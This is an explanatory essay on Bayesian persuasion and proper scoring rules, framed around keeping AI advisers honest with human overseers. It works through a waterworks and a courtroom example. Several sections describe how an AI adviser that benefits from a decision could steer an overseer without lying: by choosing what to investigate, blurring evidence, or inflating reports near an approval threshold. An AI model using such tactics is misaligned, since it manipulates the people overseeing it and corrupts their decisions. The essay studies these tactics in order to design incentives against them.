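# Requiring an AI to report its full posterior through proper scoring rules

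## How an adviser can steer a decision without lying

An AI adviser gathers information and reports it to a human overseer, who makes the decision. The overseer depends on the report because she has not seen what the adviser saw. Even an adviser that never states anything false chooses which files to open, which tests to run and which results to report. If it benefits more from one decision than another, those choices can be enough to bring that decision about.

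An adviser can raise the chance of a decision it prefers by choosing what a rational receiver learns, without making false statements. Economists call this Bayesian persuasion. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows when this benefits the adviser and how to do it best. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019), a survey, lists three ways to change what people do, which are to alter their incentives, make some action technically easier, or control what they learn. One proposed remedy for a persuasive AI uses incentives to counter its control over what the overseer learns, by setting rewards so that the AI does best by telling the overseer everything it can find out.

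### States, beliefs and signals

Suppose the overseer runs a waterworks and must decide whether to keep a pump going. The state space has three possibilities, exactly one of which is true: the pump is sound, it has a worn bearing, or it has a cracked shaft. Before anyone tests the pump, the overseer's prior probabilities for these are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

A signal, as the term is used here, is the whole rule that fixes how likely each possible message is in each state, not just the message that arrives. Suppose a vibration test has an alarm that goes off for every faulty pump and for a third of sound ones. When it goes off, the overseer applies Bayes' rule. She multiplies each state's prior probability by the chance of an alarm in that state, which gives 0.2 for "sound", 0.3 for "worn" and 0.1 for "cracked", then rescales these to add up to 1. Her updated belief, or posterior, is 1/3 for "sound",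 1/2 for "worn" and 1/6 for "cracked". If the alarm had stayed quiet, she would have been certain that the pump was sound.

A partition divides the state space into cells, such as "sound" and "faulty". After the alarm, an adviser reporting on that partition gives probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. Both are correct, but they omit how the 2/3 is split between a bearing fault that can wait until Friday and a shaft fault that needs repair sooner.

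### The prosecutor

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor wants a conviction and a judge wants the right verdict. Both start with a 0.3 probability that the defendant is guilty, and the judge convicts if she comes to think the probability is at least 0.5. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order, and what to ask the expert witness. The judge sees which investigation he chose, and he must by law report its full outcome.

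If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge's probability of guilt stays at 0.3 and she acquits everybody. If he orders an investigation that always reveals the truth, she convicts the guilty 30 percent. He can get many more convictions with an investigation that has two possible results, g (which looks like guilt) and i (which looks like innocence). For a guilty defendant, the investigation always returns g. For an innocent one, it returns i with probability 4/7 and g with probability 3/7.

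If there are 1,000 defendants, the 300 guilty ones all produce g. Of the 700 innocent ones, 400 produce i and 300 produce g. The judge therefore sees g 600 times, and half of those defendants are guilty. Her posterior probability of guilt is 0.5 after g and 0 after i. At 0.5 she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting, but in the model, ties go in the prosecutor's favour, so she convicts. Moving a few innocent defendants from g to i would remove the tie, and the prosecutor would lose only those few convictions.

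| Investigation | Convictions per 1,000 | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 700 |
| Fully informative | 300 | 0 | 1,000 |
| The prosecutor's best | 600 | 300 | 700 |

The last column follows from the same arithmetic. The judge gets no more verdicts right with the prosecutor's investigation than she would by acquitting every defendant without a hearing, so the prosecutor, who chose the investigation, gets all the benefit of the information.

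The two posteriors must average to the prior: 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. An investigation sorts defendants into groups without changing who is guilty, so the average share of guilty people across the groups, weighted by group size, stays at 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow call a set of posteriors that meets this condition Bayes plausible. They prove that some signal can produce any such set, so the condition is the only limit on the sender.

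This also shows why the conviction rate cannot exceed 60 percent. The judge convicts only when her belief in guilt is at least 0.5, and her beliefs must average 0.3, so the chance of conviction times 0.5 cannot exceed 0.3. A stricter judge lowers the limit. With a threshold of 0.9, it is 0.3/0.9, or about 33 percent, which is only slightly above the 30 percent that full information yields.

On a graph of the prosecutor's payoff against the judge's belief, the payoff is a single step, 0 below a belief of 0.5 and 1 from there on. A signal with two results picks two points on this graph, and the prosecutor's expected payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining them. Full information joins the points at beliefs 0 and 1, which gives a height of 0.3 at the prior of 0.3. The prosecutor's signal joins the points at beliefs 0 and 0.5, which gives 0.6. A sender whose payoff curves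 upward in the receiver's beliefs (a convex payoff) does best by disclosing everything, and one whose payoff curves downward does best by disclosing nothing. A step fits neither case, and any adviser who cares about a yes-or-no decision has a step payoff. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that if the receiver chooses from a finite list of actions, and there is any information the sender would be glad to share, then the sender gains from persuasion at almost every prior. The gain can become very small when the list of actions is long and finely graded.

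The prosecutor never lies or withholds results, so rules against either would not affect him. He steers the judge only by choosing what to find out, even though she knows what he wants and why he designed the investigation as he did, and reasons about it perfectly.

### How much the courtroom assumes

The example holds even if the prosecutor can order another test when he dislikes a result. Kamenica points out that "run test A, and if it comes back negative, run test B" is itself a signal, so the prosecutor has already considered it when he picks the best one. The example can also accommodate real investigations, which cannot discover the whole truth. If the state is defined as the result of the best investigation available, choosing a signal means choosing how much to blur what that investigation could reveal.

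In *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and they willingly disclose evidence against the accused. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the same outcomes are possible without a duty to report, provided that whatever the sender does report is verifiable and the receiver knows which test he ran.

The theory does require commitment, meaning that the receiver knows the sender's signal and the sender sticks to it. An AI adviser may not meet this condition. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Truthful AI Advisors* that it does not, because a language model reads its material before it writes and nothing binds it to a policy announced beforehand. They instead use the older theory of cheap talk, in which the sender can say anything without penalty and nobody can check it. In their game, a model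 is given a number between 0 and 1 and does best if the receiver's guess is above that number by a fixed bias. Cheap-talk theory predicts that the sender will name only a broad interval containing the number, with the scale divided into as few as two intervals at the largest bias tested. Eight models instead mostly announced the number plus the bias, so a receiver who knows the bias can subtract it to recover the number. On a scale where 1 means that the receiver learns everything, the models scored about 0.82 at the largest bias, compared with 0.18 in the theory's most informative equilibrium. The 0.82 figure excludes one model that often broke the required format.

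This is evidence against assuming that today's models persuade strategically by default, but it is weaker than it looks. Hasani Balyani and colleagues point out that in that game, against a receiver who had learned to read the messages, the models would have done worse by naming intervals than they did by revealing the number. They also found that reasoning models could often state the right intervals once told how many the theory prescribes.

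*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) shows that a reward tied to the receiver's action can train a model to produce more of that action. In its experiments, one language model tried to shift another's stance on a debating claim, measured on a seven-point scale. DeepSeek-R1 gained 0.23 points with one message and 1.27 over three rounds. Reinforcement learning on the receiver's response raised a small model's three-round gain from 0.21 to 0.38. These gains are poor measurements of Bayesian persuasion in the strict sense, because they mix the selection of facts with wording and tone and depend heavily on the receiver. A single message from DeepSeek-R1 moved one receiver by 0.23 points and another by 1.48.

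The lack of formal commitment may also matter less than it first appears. In one of Kamenica's examples, a school may know every pupil's ability before it decides how coarsely to grade, and the theory still applies as long as employers know the grading policy. A deployed model that answers many questions in much the same way is fairly similar to that school. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) describes a sender who strategically chooses which outcome to disclose. The receiver allows for this and still ends up with the same beliefs as if the sender had committed. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) models an algorithm designed to pick which features of a case to show a human decision-maker, and treats its selection rule as a signal in the same sense as the prosecutor's. In any case, Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender with commitment gains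 at least as much as in any other form of communication, so the prosecutor's 60 percent is an upper bound on what an adviser without commitment could achieve with a rational judge.

### When one signal beats another for every purpose

To require an adviser to be "as informative as possible", we need a way to compare signals, preferably one that does not depend on the decision at hand. *Comparison of Experiments*, by the statistician David Blackwell (1951), starts from a definition by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman: one signal is more informative than another if, in every possible decision problem, any results attainable with the second are also attainable with the first. Nobody could check every decision problem, but Blackwell connected the definition to a condition that can be checked, which is whether the second signal is a garbling of the first. A garbling is a signal that can be produced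 from another by adding noise or merging messages.

The prosecutor's signal is a garbling of full information. Suppose a fully informative investigation produces a slip reading "guilty" or "innocent", always correctly, and a clerk retypes each slip before the judge sees it. He types g for every "guilty". For every "innocent", he draws a ball from an urn with three white balls and four black ones, and types g for white and i for black. The judge then receives exactly the prosecutor's signal. A judge with the original slips could have them retyped the same way and rule on the result, so she can never do worse with the originals, whatever she has to decide. No clerk can recover the original slips from the retyped ones, because half the g's come from guilty defendants and half from innocent ones. The original slips move the judge's belief in guilt to 0 or 1, while the retyped ones move it to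 0 or 0.5. The average belief is the same but the spread is smaller, which is the general mark of a garbling, as the worked examples in QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* illustrate.

It is easy to prove that a garbling of a signal is never more useful than the signal itself. It is harder to prove the converse, that if one signal is at least as useful as another for every decision, the second is a garbling of the first. Blackwell proved the converse in 1951 for two states, which covers the courtroom example. Sherman and Stein extended it to signals with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell removed that restriction in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953).

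Two features of this order matter for an AI adviser. First, it is only a partial order. A test that detects only worn bearings and a test that detects only cracked shafts are not garblings of each other, so if the budget covers one test, neither is the best choice for every purpose. Once the evidence is in hand, though, passing on all of it beats passing on any selection, because a selection is a garbling of the whole. Second, Blackwell showed that replacing each outcome of an experiment with the posterior it leads to is just as good for every decision about the same states. An overseer who trusts the adviser's reasoning therefore loses nothing, as far as those states go, by receiving probabilities instead of the raw evidence.

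### Paying for the most informative report

A prosecutor's incentives come with his job, but developers set at least part of an AI's incentives through training. The proposal is therefore to ask the AI for its full posterior, meaning its probability for every state after all its evidence, and to reward the report using a strictly proper scoring rule. Such a rule scores the report against the eventual outcome, and the AI's expected score is highest only when it reports its actual belief. The AI's expected reward is then a convex function of its belief, whereas the prosecutor's is a step function. The philosopher Pruss (2025) explains in a blog post that one experiment is at least as good as another under every proper scoring rule exactly when it passes Blackwell's comparison of convex functions. An AI rewarded only in this way has no reason to garble what it knows and some reason to learn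 more.

Requiring the AI to report its full posterior under a proper scoring rule might not end persuasion if the AI also gains from what the overseer decides, or if it influences which distinctions the report draws and which concepts it uses to describe the world. The scheme also requires communicating a probability for every state to a person who must then use them all, whereas the judge only had to compare one number with 0.5.

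A short discussion on LessWrong, a forum where people debate AI risk, reached a similar conclusion. An economist new to the field suggested Bayesian persuasion as a model for learning from an AI that might manipulate its listeners. One commenter replied that people choose the AI's reward, so they could penalise it for withholding the state of the world, and that the harder problem was getting it to report that state truthfully. In theory, a proper scoring rule addresses both problems, since a false report lowers the expected score just as a vague one does. The commenter's other objection, that someone must define all the possible states beforehand, is harder to answer. In the courtroom example, the charge sheet had already defined them. But even for next week's movement in Apple's share price, the states would be combinations of iPhone sales, hours people spend on their Macs and anything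 else that affects the price, and the commenter expected that in most cases nobody could list them all.

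## How a proper scoring rule pays for a complete report

Suppose for now that someone has listed the states, as the charge sheet did in the courtroom example, and that the true one eventually becomes known. The scoring rule is then a formula that calculates the adviser's numerical reward from the report and the true state.

The most obvious formula, which pays the adviser the probability it gave to the true state, fails because the adviser can expect to earn more by exaggerating. After the vibration alarm at the waterworks, the adviser's posterior is 1/3 for "sound", 1/2 for "worn" and 1/6 for "cracked". If it reports this, it expects to earn (1/3)² + (1/2)² + (1/6)², or about 0.39. If it claims to be certain of a worn bearing, it expects to earn 0.50, because it will be right half the time. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, find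 that the formula also encourages forecasters of continuous quantities to exaggerate whatever they think most likely.

### Proper and strictly proper rules

S(p, i) is the reward for reporting the probabilities p when state i is true. An adviser who believes q and reports p has an expected reward equal to the average of S(p, i) over the states, weighted by q. A scoring rule is proper if, for every q, no report has a higher expected reward than q. It is strictly proper if, for every q, all other reports have a lower one.

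A rule that gives the adviser a score of 1 if the state it called most likely is the true one, and 0 otherwise, is proper but not strictly proper. It is proper because no report has a higher expected score than the honest one. It is not strictly proper because any report that ranks "worn" as most likely has the same expected score of 1/2, including one that moves most of the probability of a cracked shaft to "sound". The rule therefore gives the adviser no incentive either to mislead the overseer about the shaft or to be honest about it.

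Two strictly proper rules are standard. The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to the true state, ln p_i. The Brier score is minus the sum of the squared differences between the report and a perfect one, which would put 1 on the true state and 0 on the rest. This equals 2p_i − (p_1² + p_2² + … ) − 1. Both scores have a maximum of 0, which a perfect report earns. The Brier score never falls below −2, but the log score is minus infinity if the adviser gave the true state probability 0. Much of the recent literature reverses the signs so that lower is better, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes.

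To illustrate strict properness, suppose the adviser's actual posterior for the pump is (1/3, 1/2, 1/6), but it reports (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), which makes the pump look healthier.

| Rule and report | If sound | If worn | If cracked | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, honest | −0.722 | −0.389 | −1.056 | −0.611 |
| Brier, shaded | −0.420 | −0.620 | −1.220 | −0.653 |
| Log, honest | −1.099 | −0.693 | −1.792 | −1.011 |
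| Log, shaded | −0.693 | −0.916 | −2.303 | −1.073 |

The shaded report scores better if the pump is sound. But the adviser thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the pump is not sound, so shading the report loses it 0.042 on the Brier score and 0.062 on the log score, on average.

### The curve behind every rule

Let G(q) be the expected score of an adviser that believes q and reports it honestly. On a yes-or-no question such as guilt, q is a single number between 0 and 1, and G is a curve over that range. McCarthy in 1956 and Savage in 1971 showed that this score curve determines everything about a proper rule, and Gneiting and Raftery give a rigorous version of the result. A rule is proper exactly when G is convex and the rewards have the form

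S(p, guilty) = G(p) + (1 − p) G′(p)

S(p, innocent) = G(p) − p G′(p)

where G′(p) is the slope of the curve at p. (If the curve has a kink at p, any slope that keeps the line below the curve will do.)

On a graph, these formulas correspond to the tangent to the curve at the reported probability p. The adviser receives the height of that line at the right-hand edge of the graph if the defendant is guilty, and its height at the left-hand edge if he is innocent. An adviser that believes q therefore expects to receive the height of the line at q. A convex curve never dips below its tangents, so the adviser expects the most from the tangent that touches the curve at q, which it gets by reporting q. If the curve is strictly convex, each tangent touches it at only one point, so every other report has a lower expected score. Conversely, any proper rule gives a convex curve. The expected score for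 any given report is a straight line in q, and under a proper rule G(q) is the height of the highest of these lines at each q. The highest of a set of straight lines always forms a convex curve.

If G(p) = p², the rule gives a score of 1 − (1 − p)² when the defendant is guilty and −p² when he is innocent. This is half the Brier score, plus a bonus of 1 whenever the defendant is guilty. The adviser cannot affect the bonus, so it has the same incentives as under the Brier score.

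The gap between the curve and the tangent is the price of misreporting. An adviser that believes q and reports p loses

G(q) − G(p) − G′(p)(q − p)

which mathematicians call a Bregman divergence. For G(p) = p² it is (q − p)². For the Brier score with several states, it is the sum of the squared differences, so the shaded pump report lost (1/6)² + (1/10)² + (1/15)², or 0.042. An error half as large costs a quarter as much, which makes very slight shading almost free. For the log score, the loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of q_i ln(q_i/p_i) over the states. That quantity is positive unless p and q are the same, and Frongillo and Waggoner (2024), in *Recent Trends in Information Elicitation*, need only this fact to prove that the log score is proper.

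### What a garbled report costs

Before it investigates, an adviser does not know which posterior it will reach, so its expected score is the average of G over the possible posteriors. Suppose the prosecutor's pay now depends on the score of his report instead of on convictions, with the curve G(p) = p². A fully informative investigation leaves him certain of guilt for 30 percent of defendants and certain of innocence for the rest, so he expects to earn 0.3 × 1² + 0.7 × 0², or 0.30. His old persuasive investigation leads to a posterior of 0.5 for 60 percent of defendants and 0 for the other 40 percent, so he expects to earn 0.6 × 0.5², or 0.15. If he does not investigate, he reports 0.3 every time and expects to earn 0.3², or 0.09.

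| Investigation | Score with curve p² | Log score | Log-score gain over the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully informative | 0.30 | 0 | 0.611 |
| The prosecutor's persuasive one | 0.15 | −0.416 | 0.195 |
| None | 0.09 | −0.611 | 0 |

The log scores are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The last column subtracts the log score that the overseer's prior would have received on the same states. This subtraction does not affect incentives, because the adviser cannot influence the prior's score. Dividing by a benchmark's score is riskier. Gneiting and Raftery warn that the "skill scores" popular in weather forecasting, which divide by the difference between a perfect forecast's score and a reference forecast's score, are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper.

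The ranking in the table holds for any garbling and any convex curve. A garbled message could have come from several different pieces of original evidence, each with its own posterior. The posterior after the message is the average of these, weighted by the probability of each piece of evidence given the message. By Jensen's inequality, a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function, so an honest report based on the message earns no more than honest reports based on the original evidence would have earned on average. If the curve is strictly convex, the two are equal only when all the evidence that could lie behind the message leads to the same posterior, in which case the garbling removes no information about the states.

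In the courtroom example, half of the defendants with result g are guilty. An adviser who could tell the guilty from the innocent would score 1 for the guilty and 0 for the innocent, an average of 0.5, while one who could not would score 0.25. This loss of 0.25 applies to 60 percent of cases, which accounts for the difference of 0.15 between the first two rows.

The prosecutor still has this loss if he investigates fully but then reports the results imprecisely. If he reports 0.5, he scores −0.25 instead of 0 when he knows the defendant is innocent, and 0.75 instead of 1 when he knows the defendant is guilty.

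Statisticians and economists have found this result several times. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) calls it information monotonicity. *The role of the information set for forecasting* (2014) proves that adding information improves the expected score of an ideal forecast unless the forecast stays the same.

### Scoring rules as decisions in disguise

A garbling is no improvement under any proper rule, because every proper rule is equivalent to a decision problem. To turn a decision problem into a proper rule, the overseer chooses the best action for the probabilities the adviser reports and pays the adviser whatever she gains. A false report can't lead her to an action that the adviser expects to gain her more, so the resulting rule is proper. Conversely, any proper rule is a decision problem in which the available actions are the possible reports. *Trustworthy AI* (Wu, 2025),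 a dissertation on scoring rules, proves both directions in a few lines.

For example, if the judge values a correct verdict at 1 and a wrong one at 0, her score curve is the larger of p and 1 − p, two straight lines that meet at 0.5. This rule is proper but not strictly proper, because she convicts at both 0.6 and 0.9. Under a strictly proper rule, each belief has a different best action, so distinguishing between any two beliefs raises the expected score.

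For yes-or-no questions, Schervish showed in 1989 how to build any proper rule out of simple threshold decisions. Imagine a judge with threshold t, who gains 1 − t by convicting a guilty defendant, loses t by convicting an innocent one, and gets nothing from an acquittal. At belief p she expects p − t from a conviction, and she convicts if that is positive. Adding up the judges' expected gains at belief p over all thresholds from 0 to 1 with equal weight, and doubling the total, gives p². The Brier score therefore weighs all thresholds equally, while the log score puts more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1. A judge with a threshold of 0.5 gains 0.15 per defendant from full information and nothing from the persuasive investigation, while one with a threshold of 0.4 gains 0.18 and 0.06. The prosecutor designed his investigation around a single threshold, so it does badly when his reward depends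 on how well judges at all thresholds would do.

According to the version of Blackwell's theorem in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a second signal is a garbling of a first exactly when, for any prior, every convex function has at least as high an average over the first signal's posteriors as over the second's. Every convex function is the score curve of some proper rule, so a developer who wants an adviser to prefer full evidence to a garbling of it can use any strictly proper rule. The choice of rule starts to matter when neither signal is a garbling of the other, or when better evidence takes more resources to obtain.

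### One distribution of beliefs is left

The room for persuasion disappears under the following assumptions:

1. The state space is fixed before the adviser reports, and the report gives a probability for every state in it.
2. The adviser's evidence is fixed.
3. The adviser cares only about its score. It gains nothing from the overseer's decision and cannot influence which state is true.
4. It maximises its expected score, with no extra dislike of risk.
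5. Whoever pays the adviser eventually observes the true state.
6. The adviser and the overseer share a prior, the adviser updates it correctly, and the overseer knows all of this.

Let e be any evidence the adviser might see, and q_e the posterior that follows from it. Under any disclosure plan, the adviser's report can depend only on e and perhaps on a random choice of its own. After seeing e, the adviser expects any report p to earn G(q_e) minus the Bregman loss from reporting p when it believes q_e. That loss is zero if p equals q_e and positive otherwise, so the adviser reports q_e. The overseer knows this and adopts q_e as her belief. The adviser therefore cannot influence the chance that she ends up with any particular belief, which equals the chance that the evidence leads to that posterior.

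The prosecutor could originally choose any set of posteriors that averaged 0.3. If he has the full evidence and the score is his only reward, the judge must become certain of guilt for 30 percent of defendants and certain of innocence for the other 70 percent. The argument doesn't require him to commit in advance, as Kamenica and Gentzkow's model does, because each step relies only on what he prefers after seeing the evidence.

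The adviser is assumed to be neutral towards risk, because one that disliked risk would pull its reports on a yes-or-no question towards 0.5, where the Brier score is the same whatever happens. The assumption that someone observes the truth can fail badly. *Elicitability* (Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues, 2023) considers a regulator that asks a drug company what fraction of the population a new drug helps. If the regulator can test the drug on only one patient, its payments can depend only on whether that patient responds. It can then elicit the company's average estimate of the fraction, but not how uncertain the company is. With two patients, it can also elicit the variance, but no finite number of patients is enough to elicit the median. Similarly, an overseer who only ever learns whether the pump broke down can elicit an honest probability of a breakdown, but not how that probability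 is split between the bearing and the shaft.

But noise in the observation is sometimes harmless. Suppose the judge never learns who was guilty, but an appeal court later gives the right answer 90 percent of the time. An adviser that believes in guilt with probability p expects the appeal court to say "guilty" with probability 0.1 + 0.8p. Each value of p gives a different value of this probability, so scoring the adviser on the appeal court's answer still elicits p. With a squared-error score, the expected penalty for misreporting is only 0.64 times what it would be if the judge learned the truth. Azrieli and colleagues find more generally that some noise that makes data harder to learn from leaves incentives intact, provided that payments can be increased to compensate.

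Strict properness makes an adviser report what it believes, but it cannot make those beliefs correct. Blackwell's comparison assumes that the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that events given a 70 percent chance happen 70 percent of the time. Feng, Qian and Tang (2025), in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, extend the comparison to uncalibrated forecasters. In one of their examples, a forecaster usually says 0 or 100 percent and is right, but occasionally says 49 percent when the true chance of rain is 51 percent, or 51 percent when it is 49. This forecaster is at least as useful for every decision as a perfectly calibrated one that says 50 percent every day. An overseer should therefore not take calibration as a sign that a report is complete.

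### When learning costs something

An adviser that does its own research is most likely to break the assumption that its evidence is fixed. A report is complete only relative to what the adviser has learned. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) states the result in this relative form: any forecast the adviser could construct from its information is either its posterior or scores worse. An adviser that has never opened a defendant's file does best by reporting 0.3, and that report is honest.

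Whether the adviser opens the file depends on how much it stands to gain. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design* (Chen and Yu, 2021) defines the information gain as the average of G over the posteriors minus G at the prior. With the curve p², the gain from a full investigation in the courtroom is 0.30 − 0.09, or 0.21. If the effort of investigating amounts to 0.25 in the same units, the adviser will not investigate. Even if the adviser has no interest in the verdict, the judge would then know as little as if it had left out inconvenient evidence.

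Multiplying the score by a large enough number would overcome any cost, so Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, limit payments to between 0 and 1 and ask which rule gives the strongest incentive to investigate. When the adviser's only choice is whether to make the effort, the best rule for a yes-or-no question has a V-shaped curve with its lowest point at the prior. In the courtroom, this rule offers the adviser two bets. A report above 0.3 pays 1 if the defendant is guilty and nothing if he is innocent. A report below 0.3 pays 3/7 if he is innocent and nothing if he is guilty. Without an investigation, either bet has an expected payment of 0.3. With a full investigation, the adviser always picks the winning bet, and the expected payment rises to 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. The gain of 0.3 is enough to cover the cost of 0.25.

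The advantage can be much larger when the evidence is weak. If the prior is 0.5 and an investigation is equally likely to move the probability to 0.4 or 0.6, the gain is 0.10 under the V-shaped rule and 0.01 under the squared-error rule. The designer needs to know the prior to set up the V-shaped rule, but not how informative the investigation will be.

The V-shaped rule is a poor fit for someone who wants a full posterior because it is not strictly proper. It pays the same for a report of 0.5 as for a report of 1. Li and colleagues point out that mixing in a small share of a strictly proper rule fixes this. With nine parts V-shaped rule and one part squared-error rule, the gain from a full investigation is 0.291, which still covers the cost of investigating, and reporting each distinction again raises the payment. The incentive is small, though, since reporting 0.5 for a defendant known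 to be guilty lowers the payment by only 0.025, a tenth of the reduction under the squared-error rule alone.

The V-shaped rule is also best only when the adviser must choose between a full investigation and none. Suppose the adviser could stop at the prosecutor's blurred investigation. Continuing to the full investigation adds 0.15 to the squared-error score but only about 0.13 to the V-shaped score. If the adviser needs a gain of at least 0.14 to do the extra work, the adviser will do it under the squared-error rule but not under the V-shaped rule.

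Li and colleagues became interested in the problem through classrooms where students grade each other's work and are scored on how well they predict the teacher's marks. If there are many criteria, and careful reading has only a small chance of revealing the right mark on each, then averaging the scores across criteria gives students little reason to read carefully. Letting each student read the work and then choose the one criterion that counts gives a much stronger incentive. A version of this rule always achieves at least an eighth of the best possible incentive. But the student's marks on the other criteria then don't affect the score, so a complete report would again need a strictly proper component.

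An AI that can always read one more document must repeatedly decide whether to stop. Chen and Yu study a forecaster who can keep gathering evidence, and they cap the expected payment instead of every individual payment, which allows them to include the log score. Among smooth rules, the quadratic score gives the best worst-case incentive as the pieces of evidence become small, and the log score gives the best one when the evidence resembles repeated tosses of a coin with an unknown bias.

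The curve also determines what an adviser with a limited budget investigates first. With the pump's prior probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a test for worn bearings adds 0.37 to the expected Brier score and a test for cracked shafts adds 0.14. An adviser rewarded by the Brier score therefore tests the bearing first, even if a cracked shaft would wreck the building. If a strictly proper rule instead weights squared errors on "cracked" ten times as heavily, the bearing test adds 0.41 and the shaft test adds 0.95, so the adviser tests the shaft first. To set such weights, the overseer has to know before the investigation which possibilities matter most to her.

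## When the AI gains from the decision or changes the outcome

A strictly proper score guarantees an honest report only if the adviser gains nothing from the overseer's decision and cannot affect what it forecasts. An AI adviser may fail the first condition. If its training rewarded it both for accurate forecasts and for getting its plans approved, its payoff from a report is

β × (its score) + γ × (1 if the overseer takes the action the adviser prefers, 0 if not)

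where β is the accuracy weight and γ is the stake. Doubling both leaves the adviser's choices unchanged, so only their ratio matters.

### Choosing what to investigate

Suppose the prosecutor earns γ for each conviction, plus β times his score under the curve G(p) = p². Suppose also that the judge can check his report against the results of his investigation, so that all he can choose is what to investigate. For each defendant, a full investigation gives him an expected score of 0.30 and a 0.3 chance of a conviction. The persuasive investigation gives him 0.15 and 0.6. He prefers the full one if

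0.30β + 0.3γ ≥ 0.15β + 0.6γ, which means β ≥ 2γ.

Under the log score, a full investigation adds 0.416 to his expected score instead of 0.15, so the condition becomes 0.416β ≥ 0.3γ, or β ≥ 0.72γ. Most of the difference comes from the log score's larger numbers, so it doesn't make the log score nearly three times as effective. The ordinary Brier score, whose curve bends twice as sharply as p², needs only β ≥ γ.

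With the score added, the prosecutor's payoff is βp² plus a step of height γ at p = 0.5, where p is the judge's belief. The payoff curves upward on both sides of the step, so his best investigation leads only to beliefs of 0, 0.5 or 1. If β is even slightly below the threshold of 2γ, he orders the same investigation as he would without any score, and the judge convicts the same 300 innocent people.

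The required weight also depends on how suspicious the overseer must be before she acts. If she acts at a belief of t, the same calculation for the curve p² gives β ≥ γ/t for any prior below t. A judge who convicts at 0.9 needs β ≥ 1.11γ. An overseer who shuts down a pump on a 10 percent suspicion needs β ≥ 10γ if the adviser wants the shutdown. She accepts up to nine false alarms for each real fault, so the adviser can get many more shutdowns by blurring the evidence, with little loss of accuracy. With the log score, which puts more weight on extreme thresholds, she needs β ≥ 2.8γ.

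### Misreporting the results

Now suppose the judge sees only the reported probability and believes it. The prosecutor has investigated fully and knows the defendant is innocent. Reporting 0.5 instead of 0 lowers his score by 0.25 but gets him a conviction, so he lies unless β ≥ 4γ, which is twice the weight that the choice of investigation required. Under the log score, the lie lowers his score by ln 2, or about 0.69, so honesty requires β ≥ 1.44γ, again twice as much as the choice of investigation did.

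The lie reduces the score less than a blurred investigation does, because it lowers the score for only one defendant. A blurred investigation also lowers it for the guilty defendant who is mixed with the innocent one. The lie also has worse consequences. If β is below 4γ, the judge convicts all 1,000 defendants, including 700 innocent ones.

If the overseer decides on the reported number alone and investigating takes no effort or resources, an adviser that can misreport freely never gains from blurring its investigation. It can investigate fully and then send whatever reports the blurred investigation would have led to. The whole problem is then how to get an honest report.

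An adviser that is sure of innocence is easier to keep honest, because it would have to misreport its belief by more to reach 0.5. One that believes in guilt with probability q loses β(0.5 − q)² in expected score by reporting 0.5. This loss is smaller than its gain γ whenever q is less than √(γ/β) below the threshold, so it reports 0.5. Even at β = 100γ, an adviser with any belief between 0.4 and 0.5 reports 0.5. Increasing β narrows this range, but no finite β eliminates it.

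### Setting the bar above the break-even point

*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) works out how an overseer can allow for reports that she knows are inflated near her threshold. In its model, an AI agent asks for permission to act without human review. The agent knows the probability p that its action will succeed and reports a number r. A strictly proper score rewards the report with weight β. The overseer grants approval, which is worth γ to the agent, with probability q(r), and she fixes the function q in advance.

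Suppose the agent wants to restart a pump on its own. Compared with sending an engineer, a successful restart is worth 6 to the overseer and a failed one is worth −4. She breaks even when the probability of success, p, is 0.4, so ideally she would approve exactly the agents with a higher p.

An affine (straight-line) approval rule cannot achieve this. If agents with beliefs below 0.4 are never approved, the rule must never approve a report below 0.4, since otherwise an agent with that belief could report it honestly and sometimes be approved. A straight line that is zero over an interval is zero everywhere, so the overseer would approve nobody. The graph of her best rule must therefore jump or bend, provided approval isn't so valuable that an agent at the break-even point would claim certainty to get it.

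An approval rule leaves every agent honest only if it doesn't depend on the report, in which case it can't screen anyone. Under the curve p², shifting a report by a small amount d loses the agent about βd². If the approval rule has slope s at that point, the shift also gains the agent γsd, which is larger than the loss when d is small enough. A rule that is a sloping straight line also shifts reports, but under the Brier score it shifts them all by the same amount as long as they stay between 0 and 1, so the overseer can subtract that amount. A rule that separates good requests from bad ones leads agents with a whole range of beliefs to give the same report, so the overseer can't recover their beliefs from it.

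The overseer can solve this by setting the approval threshold at the report where an agent whose belief is at the break-even point would lose as much accuracy score as it would gain from approval. Lovén and Tarkoma call this the reserve report. In their running example, the curve is p², the break-even point is 0.4 and γ/β is 0.09. The reserve r solves (r − 0.4)² = 0.09, so r = 0.7, and the overseer approves reports of 0.7 or more.

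| Agent's belief | Accuracy cost of reporting 0.70 | Report | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.160 | 0.30 | Refuse |
| 0.39 | 0.096 | 0.39 | Refuse |
| 0.41 | 0.084 | 0.70 | Approve |
| 0.55 | 0.023 | 0.70 | Approve |
| 0.80 | (no need) | 0.80 | Approve |

The overseer makes every decision as she would have if she could see the agent's belief. If she had naively set the bar at 0.4, every agent with a belief above 0.1 would have reported at least 0.4 and been approved.

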